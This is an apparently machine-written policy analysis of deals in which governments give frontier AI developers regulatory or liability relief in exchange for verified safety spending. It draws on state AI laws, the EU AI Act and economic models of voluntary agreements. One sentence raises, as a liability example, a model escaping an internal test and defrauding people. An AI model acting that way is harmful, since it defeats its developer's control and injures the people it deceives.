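# Exchanging regulatory relief for verified safety investment by AI developers

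## What the exchange is and which rules it could relax

An exchange of regulatory relief for safety investment is a bargain between a government and a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The government lightens some legal burden on the developer (regulatory relief) or gives it money or resources (public support). In return, the developer spends more on reducing the harm its models may do, and someone else can check that it has. OpenAI (2025) made an early proposal along these lines in March 2025, when it responded to a White House request for ideas on a national AI plan. It asked for relief from state AI rules and offered the federal government voluntary access to models.

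### The parts of a deal

OpenAI complained that state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills in the first weeks of that year, and that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. It proposed a partnership that any AI company could join. Members would let federal agencies test their models, on secure government premises where necessary, and would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities.

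The largest benefit the government would give in return was preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Members would no longer have to follow state rules on the security of frontier models. They would also get classified intelligence about threats, protection for the information they shared, and an easier route to government contracts. Insurance Journal quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, as saying that part of the incentive for sharing models ought to be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

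Any deal also needs someone to check performance and a consequence for breach, and OpenAI's plan was weak on both. The Department of Commerce would run the partnership, perhaps through a remodelled US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested frontier models. Its staff would look at models but would have no spending to check, because OpenAI promised none. Membership was to be "purely voluntary and optional", and OpenAI proposed no penalty for a company that took the relief and then withheld its next model.

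The White House could not have delivered its side either, since OpenAI conceded in a footnote that only an act of Congress can displace state law. OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute test its models before release, so part of what it offered in March 2025 was something it had already agreed to do. A deal's additionality is the part of a developer's effort that would not have happened without the deal, and OpenAI's offer had rather little of it.

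Since then the government has obtained the access without granting regulatory relief in return. The Safety Institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that sets up voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). The order creates no licence or approval requirement (Built In, *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). At the end of November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were still an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group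 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

A government with relief to offer should therefore ask for more than access. In the deals examined here, it asks for safety investment, meaning money, staff time or compute that the developer spends to reduce the harm its models may do. These deals depend on verification, meaning a check by someone else that the developer made the investment and described it accurately. All the calculations use an invented developer that spends $10 billion a year on research and development, of which $300 million (3%) goes to safety. The government asks it to raise safety spending to $800 million (8% of the same budget), so the two sides are bargaining over an extra $500 million a year.

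### Orders, subsidies and pledges

A mandate leaves the developer no choice. Illinois, for instance, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028, and a company that complies only avoids a fine. With an unconditional subsidy, the government pays developers without requiring any safety work. The US research tax credit, for example, lowers a company's tax bill for qualifying research, whether that research makes a model more capable or safer.

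In an unrewarded pledge, the developer makes a promise and the government gives nothing in return. The major developers were publishing frontier AI frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, before any state required them to. New York's legislators acknowledged this in the findings of their AI law, published by the New York State Senate, but also found that not every developer was giving information consistent and sufficient to protect the public. The exchange requires the developer's consent, as a pledge does, and the government provides a benefit to the developer, as it does with a subsidy, but here the benefit depends on the developer's performance.

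### Why developers may spend too little, and why a government might pay

The first reason to expect too little safety spending is that much of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra $500 million would cut the yearly chance of an accident costing other people $100 billion from 2% to 1%. The expected saving to society is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year, which is twice the cost. But the developer's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. If that is $30 billion, the company's expected saving is only $300 million, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't spend the money and the public continues to bear the higher risk.

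Competition to be first has the same effect. Compute used for safety tests can't be used for training, and each week of testing before a release gives rivals another week to release first. Each company might accept a slower pace if all the others did, but none gains by slowing down alone. California's legislators made a similar point in the state's AI law, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

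Nobody has measured how large the shortfall is. Developers already have reasons to invest in safety, including lawsuits, reputation and customers who will not buy a model that leaks their data. Some safety work also improves the product, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The underinvestment argument is strongest for work without these benefits, such as tests for dangerous capabilities that few customers will ask about, or research that rivals can use for free.

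If the shortfall is real, the government could order companies to make it good, but officials may not know what to order and may lack the authority to order it. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends disclosure laws on the ground that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Ordering good research on an unsolved problem is much harder than ordering a document and checking that it exists. Offering something in exchange for the research lets the developer, who knows more, choose the method. Without a statute from Congress, a president has little power to command a private company's research budget, but may have contracts, land or computing power to offer.

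Neither point shows that offering regulatory relief is better than requiring the safety investment. An order that binds every developer addresses the race between them more directly than a bargain with one company does, and relief rewards the firms that create the risk.

### The rules in force

A government can relax only rules that already exist. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. The rules that bind frontier developers come from three states, the European Union and ordinary liability law. The table's state rows come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and its last row comes from the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024.

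| Rule | Start date | Developers with the fullest duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Independent audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training and $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Same | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
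| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Same | 72 hours | Yearly | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay | No yearly audit; the developer must evaluate its models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

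The state laws share the same basic requirements. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it.

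In New York, the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026). But the company writes the framework, and none of the three laws sets a level of safety spending, so the invented developer could comply by spending either $300 million or $800 million. Relief from these laws can achieve only a limited amount because they mostly require a company to give the state information, and a government that waived them would lose information it needs to judge whether the developer is keeping its side of a deal.

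New York's law has changed the most in recent months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that by late November the state had opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1, 2027, and the attorney general had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in funding will help review the frameworks companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

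New York and Illinois have already built a small conditional exchange into their statutes. If a federal law or guidance document sets incident-reporting standards at least equivalent to New York's, the state may designate it. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then counts as complying with New York's reporting rule, so long as it sends the state copies of its reports. If it falls short of the federal standard, it has broken New York law, which is the kind of consequence for breach that OpenAI left out. The Illinois clause also covers risk mitigation and audits, but a federal regime qualifies only if it includes independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

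Congress could displace all three laws, and several bills would do so to some degree. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that after the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers, the House sponsor of one leading bill was redrafting it to override only weaker state laws.

The EU AI Act requires more than disclosure. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A duty to reduce risk can force a company to spend money in a way that a duty to publish does not, but an American government cannot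 waive any of the Act's requirements.

Ordinary tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, applies alongside all these statutes. In a typical negligence case, the victim must show that the company owed a duty of care and caused the damage by breaching it. Courts have little experience of applying this test to frontier models, and causation would often be hard to prove. The New York and Illinois AI laws give victims no new right to sue, and New York's expressly preserves existing rights and remedies. Damages have no fixed cap like those on the fines in the table, so protection from lawsuits could be worth far more to a developer than protection from enforcement by a state attorney general.

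For the invented developer, it would take about 167 fines at the $3 million maximum to equal one year of the extra $500 million. Avoided compliance costs would not make up the difference, since Latham & Watkins expect that developers already equipped for the California and New York laws will need no significant new spending for the Illinois one for more than a year. Relief from SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI cited in 2025 as an example of what it wanted relief from, would have been worth more, but Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the bill in September 2024. Its fines ran up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or up to $100 million and $300 million for a model that used $1 billion of compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares those percentages with the $1 million cap in SB 53.

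An EU fine could reach $500 million for a company with about $17 billion in turnover, but only the EU can offer relief from it. In the United States, liability is the only existing burden large enough that relief from it alone could cover the cost of the deal. But that relief would also weaken the developer's own reason to invest in safety. In the accident example, the developer expected to save $300 million a year by being safer, and a government shield against lawsuits would eliminate whatever part of that saving came from avoiding them.

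## Deciding whether a deal would beat a rule

Existing rules cost frontier developers little, so a government may gain more leverage from a harsher rule it has not yet passed. A developer offered a deal has to consider this background threat, which is the rule or sanction it expects without a deal, weighted by how likely it is. Economists developed this theory by studying polluters who agreed to cut emissions so that legislators would not order them to.

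### What a developer would accept

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator who bargains with a single polluting firm. If the talks fail, the legislature imposes a requirement with some fixed probability. The firm should therefore accept any agreement that costs it less than the requirement's expected cost, and the regulator should accept any agreement that does more good than the requirement's expected benefit. They showed that an agreement that benefits both always exists, but the amount of pollution the firm cuts depends on how likely legislation is. They returned to whether such agreements are good or bad for the environment in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

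The same reasoning gives the lowest price the invented developer would accept. Suppose a proposed law would cost it $700 million a year and has a 50% chance of passing, so that its expected cost is $350 million a year. The government offers a deal that averts the law and requires the extra $500 million of safety spending. The developer would be $150 million a year worse off, so it signs only if the government adds relief or support worth at least that much. If the law has only a 20% chance, its expected cost is $140 million and the developer needs $360 million. In general:

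relief needed = cost of the deal − (probability of the rule × cost of the rule)

Once the probability passes about 71%, the law's expected cost exceeds $500 million and the developer should sign without any relief.

The calculation assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, so it treats a 50% chance of losing $700 million as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $350 million. A more cautious company might pay $400 million to avoid the risk, and so need only $100 million of relief. The calculation also assumes that signing removes the threat entirely. If the deal only lowers the law's chances from 50% to 10%, it saves the developer an expected $280 million, and the relief has to rise to $220 million.

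The timing of the law also matters. If the deal runs for five years but the law could not take effect before the third year, the developer pays $2.5 billion to avoid an expected $1.05 billion (ignoring interest), a difference of $1.45 billion, or $290 million a year.

Finally, the calculation treats safety spending as a pure cost. In the earlier accident example, the extra $500 million saved the developer's owners an expected $300 million a year. If that is right, the deal's net cost to them is $200 million, which is less than the expected cost of the law, so they would sign without anything extra in return. If the law would bring the same saving, its expected net cost is also $200 million, and they would only break even by signing. The developer knows much more about this saving than the government does and has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

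### How much protection each route gives

A price the developer would accept may still be a bad bargain for the public. To compare the deal with the law, suppose the $700 million law would produce 100 units of safety, and that costs rise with the square of safety, so twice as much safety costs four times as much. Economists often assume costs rise like this because companies do the cheapest work first.

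| Chance of the law | Expected cost to the developer | Relief needed for the $500 million deal | Average safety if there is no deal | Most safety a deal can win without relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $140 million | $360 million | 20 units | 45 units |
| 50% | $350 million | $150 million | 50 units | 71 units |
| 80% | $560 million | None | 80 units | 89 units |

Every row leaves room for a deal that does better than the law would on average. The developer gains because a moderate, certain effort costs it less than a gamble on a very expensive one. The government can take part of that gain as extra safety, but how much depends on how well it bargains. At a 50% chance, a government eager to announce a deal might settle for 51 units, which is barely better than leaving the bill to pass or fail.

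The $500 million deal would produce about 85 units. That is more than the 50 units the public could expect without a deal, but less than the 100 the law would produce if it passed. If officials sign the deal and the bill would have become law, they have lowered safety and also granted regulatory relief in exchange. With a weak threat and no relief, a deal can secure at most 45 units, and the public gives up its chance of 100.

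A government also has some influence over whether a bill passes. If support from the president or legislative leaders could raise its chances from 20% to 50%, the most the developer would do without relief would rise from 45 units to 71. They should therefore find out what they can get by backing the bill before offering relief. Segerson and Miceli found that a stronger threat of legislation generally brings more pollution control, and that an agreement can reach the socially best level if legislation is likely enough, though this isn't guaranteed.

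When a threatened law would apply to several companies, each would prefer that the others make the effort needed to avert it. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) studied an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a common target, and found that some firms have a reason to join even if others free-ride. In AI, two developers might spend enough on safety to persuade Congress to drop a bill, while a third spends nothing and also escapes it.

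### Effort that keeps a law away

A developer can also try to prevent a law without negotiating. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; journal version 2000) models companies that reduce pollution in advance so that the public does not bother to campaign. The companies first choose a level of voluntary pollution control that they cannot later reverse. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising. If they do, they and the companies lobby against each other over how much further control the government should require. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods.

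Because campaigning costs money, developers can prevent a campaign for an AI safety law by offering less protection than the campaign would win. Suppose a campaign would win protection that its supporters value at $200 million, but would cost them $60 million. In the simplest case, where the developers' voluntary work does not change what a campaign would win, they can prevent it by offering protection worth slightly more than $140 million. If campaigning cost more than $200 million, nobody would campaign and the developers would offer nothing. If it cost almost nothing, they would have to offer nearly the full $200 million, and might prefer to fight the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues found the same pattern in their full model. They also found that companies can prevent a campaign in more cases when they coordinate their voluntary efforts.

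Maxwell and colleagues find that, under the conditions they set, companies and consumers both do better when voluntary action prevents a lobbying fight than when the fight takes place. But the consumers' gain includes the money they save on lobbying. The protection itself can be lower than a campaign would have won, as in the $140 million example, and Maxwell and colleagues say that voluntary action may take pollution control even further from the social optimum. An official who cares about the risk of a catastrophe has to look at the level of protection, because campaigners' savings on lobbying don't help the people an accident would harm.

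Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation changes companies' behaviour by studying 17 toxic chemicals that the US government did not then regulate. Companies' total releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers used membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, to measure the strength of this threat in each state. States with more members per head had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries.

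People who care about the environment may choose to live in cleaner states, so the researchers first predicted membership from other facts about each state, such as education and voting. This helps, but states with more graduates may have had cleaner factories for reasons unrelated to any threat. A new federal law also required companies to publish their releases from 1987 onwards, so it is hard to separate the effect of the threat from that of publicity.

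The federal Environmental Protection Agency then started a voluntary programme for the same chemicals in 1991. It asked companies to cut releases by a third and then by half, and gave them publicity and some technical help in return, with no penalty for failure. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, against 22% for other reported chemicals. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme may have worked as a signal that regulation was coming. Lyon, however, argued in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) that programmes of this type may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition makes a tax impossible.

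### When the company can sign and then do nothing

The analysis so far assumes that the company keeps its word. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, assumed that it might not, because almost all the environmental agreements he knew of had no legal force. If the company breaks its promise, the regulator can only go back to the legislature and ask for the law that the deal had averted. Any law would then come later, and the company gives less weight to later costs.

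This gives even a dishonest company a reason to sign. In the invented example, a developer that signs but spends nothing delays the law by a year and saves an expected $350 million. It also keeps any relief the government granted in advance. In Glachant's model, the polluter is willing to sign any agreement, however demanding, because it can break the ones that cost too much. A developer's signature on an unenforceable deal is therefore no evidence that it will spend the money.

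In Glachant's model, the threat comes from a legislator who cares partly about public welfare and partly about campaign contributions, and whom the polluter lobbies. Let 100 stand for the socially best level of protection, and suppose the legislator gives welfare a weight of 0.64 and contributions a weight of 0.36. If costs rise with the square of protection, Glachant's formulas imply a law that delivers only 64. The polluter would accept an enforceable deal of up to 80, because a deal also saves it the cost of lobbying. In this model, a deal that courts could enforce would always beat the law.

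Without enforcement, whether a deal beats the law depends on how much the company cares about the future. If the company treats a dollar of later punishment as 90 cents today, it will keep a deal of up to 76, which is still better than the law. If it treats that dollar as 50 cents, it will keep no deal above 57, and the government should pass the law. The deal and the law are equally good when the company's weight on later punishment matches the legislator's weight on public welfare, here 0.64. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year reaches that weight when the punishment takes about four years and eight months to arrive. At 30% a year, it reaches it at about 20 months.

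A law that might arrive in three years may well give a frontier developer little reason to divert staff and compute to safety today, because its managers may believe that the next two years will decide which company leads the industry.

The more easily companies can sway legislators by lobbying, the weaker the law that a deal would replace, which makes the deal more attractive. But that law is also the punishment for breaking the deal, so a weaker law gives companies less reason to keep it. Glachant found that deals improve welfare most when legislators are moderately open to lobbying. He recommended using them selectively, and repeated that advice in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007).

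All these results depend on the regulator wanting the best outcome for the public. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, warned that some agreements can raise compliance costs and reduce welfare. As Glachant describes Hansen's approach, the regulator who negotiates is politically biased, while the legislature would have served the public. The regulator and the polluter can therefore agree on terms that benefit them both at everyone else's expense. A president who wants to announce a partnership with AI companies before an election could be in the same position as that regulator.

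### Models of AI developers

The pollution models leave out the fact that an AI model usually reaches the public through other companies' products. A rule on one company in the chain changes what the others do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that trains a general-purpose AI system and a downstream company that adapts it for a particular use. The government first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share revenue, the developer decides how far to raise the system's safety, and the downstream company decides how much to add. Either company can leave the market instead.

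In the basic version of the model, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the final product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. With the simplest numbers Laufer and colleagues use, and assuming the companies share revenue equally, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the downstream company raises it to 0.5 when there is no rule. If the government requires only the downstream company to reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the downstream company would still rather do all the work than leave the market. Final safety then drops to 0.49, and the downstream company loses almost all its profit.

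That drop is tiny, but the formulas imply that with equal sharing, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a weaker minimum in that range could lower it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that some minimum would backfire however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

Rules on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the downstream company must reach 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. Each company pays the whole cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue it brings in, so without a rule both invest too little. Each would invest more if it were sure the other would too, and the rule provides that assurance. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

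If part of a $700 million law would make developers better off by binding their partners, the law's net cost to them is less than $700 million, and they would give up less than that to avoid it. The government should then bargain only over the parts that developers would pay to escape.

In the model, companies invest in safety because customers pay for it. Harm to outsiders, which a government would also worry about, does not affect their profits. Laufer and colleagues extended the model so that companies choose both performance and safety, and again found cases of backfiring and cases where everyone gains.

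The backfiring result is especially relevant to proposals that would free developers from state rules. According to AI Central's *Free to Build*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June 2026 that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but let them regulate how people use AI. If Congress lifted the state rules on developers without replacing them, only the companies that use the models would face safety duties, the arrangement Laufer and colleagues warn about. The draft does include binding requirements for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the danger depends on how strong those requirements turn out to be.

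*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found no such backfiring. It models one developer that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The developer chooses its safety investment, then negotiates access fees, and the companies decide how much safety training to add before competing for customers. Accidents cost the companies money through lost reputation or fines, and become rarer as safety data grows. The developer bears none of these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

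Competition pushes the downstream companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because its negotiated fees never cover the full value of its safety work. The companies would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

Tsoy then compared two remedies, a minimum safety level and a subsidy. In his model, a minimum for either the developer or the downstream companies that use its AI never reduces total safety investment, and raises it if the minimum is high enough. The government doesn't have to pay companies, but a strict minimum lowers profits, and might slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market. A subsidy raises both safety and profits, but requires public money. If the downstream companies are already investing, subsidising them raises total safety.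 If the developer invests so much that the downstream companies add nothing, the subsidy has to go to the developer.

Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues to their simpler cost assumptions and their omission of downstream competition and bargaining. The claim about bargaining is only partly right, because the companies in their model do bargain over revenue shares, but before they invest. A more useful explanation is how the downstream companies behave without a rule. In Tsoy's model, they already make up for a developer's low spending by raising safety to the level that suits them, so a minimum below that level changes nothing. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, they add a fixed amount to whatever the developer provides. Only a rule makes them fill the gap up to the minimum, which lets the developer leave that work to them.

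An official could ask companies that build on frontier models whether they would do more safety work if the underlying model became less safe. Many could do more to prevent rude or misleading answers, but they could do much less about a model that helps someone design a weapon. A rule aimed only at these companies would be a poor substitute for the developer's own work on that risk.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that auditors enforce every minimum perfectly. His results therefore apply to ordinary product safety, where companies already have a commercial reason to invest. They have little bearing on rare disasters whose victims are neither customers nor users, and preventing those disasters is the main reason for asking the hypothetical developer to spend another $500 million.

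Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) model a race between AI developers in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*. In their model, punishing every risky choice can hold back work that would have benefited society. They propose letting developers choose whether to commit to safe conduct, and sanctioning those who break a commitment. This works only if someone can impose the sanctions, and the regulator in Glachant's model cannot.

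### How strong the American threat was in 2026

*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), a review of the research, notes that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best when accompanied by a strong regulatory threat. The US federal government's regulatory threat was weak at the start of June 2026. The voluntary review in the June 2 executive order covered at most 30 days before a model's release. According to AI Central, an earlier draft had a 90-day review period, which the administration reportedly shelved in May after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. This largely fits Glachant's model, in which companies weaken a rule before it applies to them.

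Later that month the administration acted without a statute, imposing export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, so Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its latest model at the government's request before releasing it. According to a July report in Claims Journal, both companies objected that the government had gone further than the safety problems justified. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

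A sudden restriction is a poor threat to back a deal on safety spending, because a developer will pay to avoid it only if the deal makes it less likely. A company that has had to switch off its best models will take the government's next warning seriously, but nothing in the reported events suggests that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by spending more on safety. Suppose the invented developer sees a 50% chance of a restriction that would cost it $700 million, and thinks that signing would reduce the chance to 40%. Signing is then worth $70 million to the developer, so the government must add $430 million of relief to get the extra $500 million of spending.

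By July the administration was looking for a more predictable system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent body that would vet AI models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. The plan was based on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. Claims Journal's unnamed sources said President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan. It was still unclear how the body would be funded and which tests it would use.

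Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal that week, in which independent experts would test models and the industry would pay. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both praised it. Their support fits what Laufer and colleagues found about companies that gain from a rule binding all of them. It would also fit Maxwell and colleagues' account, in which companies regulate themselves to prevent stricter regulation. In either case, a government cannot expect developers to spend much on safety to avoid a body they are asking for.

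Foreign competition weakened the threat further, because each strong Chinese release makes it harder for an American official to credibly threaten a costly rule. The administration sped up work on the plan after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive American systems. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, criticized the United States for "tying itself in knots" with demands such as government approval of models.

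The federal actions of 2026 concerned access to models and the timing of their release, and none would have made developers spend more on safety. ARI observed that no existing law or current proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The November elections may have made a stricter law more likely.

Nobody has published an estimate of the chance that Congress will pass a law costing a frontier developer $700 million a year, but on this record 20% looks high and 50% looks hard to defend. If the chance is 5%, avoiding the law is worth $35 million to the developer, which would still need $465 million of relief, so the government would be paying for nearly all of the investment. If the government offered $150 million because it put the chance at 50%, a developer that put it at 5% would refuse.

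## Choosing what the government offers

When the threat of a law is weak, the hypothetical developer would need another $465 million a year. A government could make up that amount with protection from lawsuits, exemption from state law, lighter supervision, or public money and resources. These options differ greatly in how much they are worth to a developer and how much the public gives up. The government also needs to be able to withdraw what it offers, because a developer that already has its whole reward gains nothing more by keeping its side of the deal.

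### Protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for liability relief. A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies, which would set safety and security standards. Any developer could ask one of these bodies to certify it, and the body would then audit the developer once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. This is a safe harbour, a provision that protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions.

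The safe harbour would prevent victims of misuse from suing a certified developer over ordinary carelessness. The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would still face lawsuits over its own use of a model, for example if one escaped from an internal test and defrauded people, and it would still have to obey statutes such as consumer protection and civil rights law.

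The private body could revoke the protection of a developer that broke its standards. If the body itself were negligent, the commission could cancel its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, since one company's disaster could expose every other company with the same certifier to lawsuits. But if a single body certified most of the leading companies, cancelling its licence would expose almost the whole industry at once, and an administration worried about competition with China might be unwilling to do it.

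Ball argues that providers of other basic technologies already have this protection. For example, fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. He adds that intelligence has so many uses that a court could call almost any harm foreseeable, and that victims would tend to sue the richest company instead of the one most at fault. He also notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme.

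The phone comparison is weak because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, while a phone company can't build a network that blocks only criminals' calls. Ball's own list of safeguards includes monitoring customers for illicit requests. The vaccine programme is also an awkward precedent, because it compensates injured people and Ball's seven-step plan contains no compensation fund. Someone harmed by a criminal using an AI model might be able to sue only the criminal.

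Liability relief also has opponents among people who dislike regulation. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development in September 2026, David Sacks replied that they should just slow down. He told them not to pretend they needed a review regime that overrides product liability, according to World Journal's *參院擬賦權政府 監管AI「注意義務」、承諾採取措施防災*. Ball answers such critics that certification takes effect before anyone is hurt. This argument is persuasive only if the certifier demands at least as much care as the fear of lawsuits would have produced.

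The accident example shows why the size of the shield matters. The invented developer's owners started with an expected loss of $600 million a year (2% of $30 billion), which the extra safety spending would halve. If every such accident involved customer misuse and courts always found the developer liable, a full shield would remove the whole $600 million, leaving the developer $100 million ahead after paying for the safety work. But the developer would no longer have any financial reason of its own to prevent the accident, so it would do only as much as the auditor required.

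Ball suggests a weaker version in which the shield covers only smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, a court could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or the shield could not apply at all. Suppose the hypothetical developer also expects $200 million a year in small misuse claims, and the shield covers only those. The deal costs it $500 million but saves it $200 million in claims and $300 million in expected accident losses. Since the developer breaks even, a modest additional payment would persuade it to agree, and its owners would still lose everything in a catastrophe.

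Either shield is worth less if courts would often rule for the developer anyway. Its value also varies between companies. Ball expects liability to burden developers that let anyone download their models the most, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can always apply stronger safeguards. Developers of downloadable models would gain the most from certification, if a certifier would accept them.

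Two bills offered liability relief in exchange for much less. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil lawsuits over errors its product makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, and the specification that sets its intended behaviour. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and keep all of this current. The developer would lose the protection for recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

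The case for the bill is that professionals already owe their clients a duty of care, and better documentation would help them judge when to trust a model. Critics can reply that this does little for a patient whose doctor had no way to spot the error. A developer that prefers to keep its specification secret can also decline the protection. In exchange for protection, the bill requires documentation but no safety spending. It would most benefit companies that sell to hospitals and law firms, and it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

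Illinois's SB 3444, which is separate from the SB 315 audit law, would go much further by freeing a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and transparency reports. A developer could also satisfy the bill by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

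OpenAI supported SB 3444 as a step towards consistent national standards, while Anthropic opposed it as a shield without accountability. Under the bill, a developer stays liable for small accidents but not for the largest ones, which is the reverse of Ball's cap. A national law on these terms could be worth $600 million a year to the invented developer, in exchange for documents that California already makes it publish. Illinois alone could offer less, since it can limit only claims under its own law. Either law would produce almost no additional safety investment. California's SB 813 was closer to Ball's approach, since it linked certification to a developer's position in court.

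### Freedom from state law

Only Congress can grant preemption, but the executive branch has tried to achieve some of the same effect on its own. A December 2025 order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission lacked that authority, as Broadband Breakfast reported. The White House also told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there, and the bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). None of these moves required developers to do anything in return.

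The June 2026 draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with federal safety standards for developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards. California would also have lost its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

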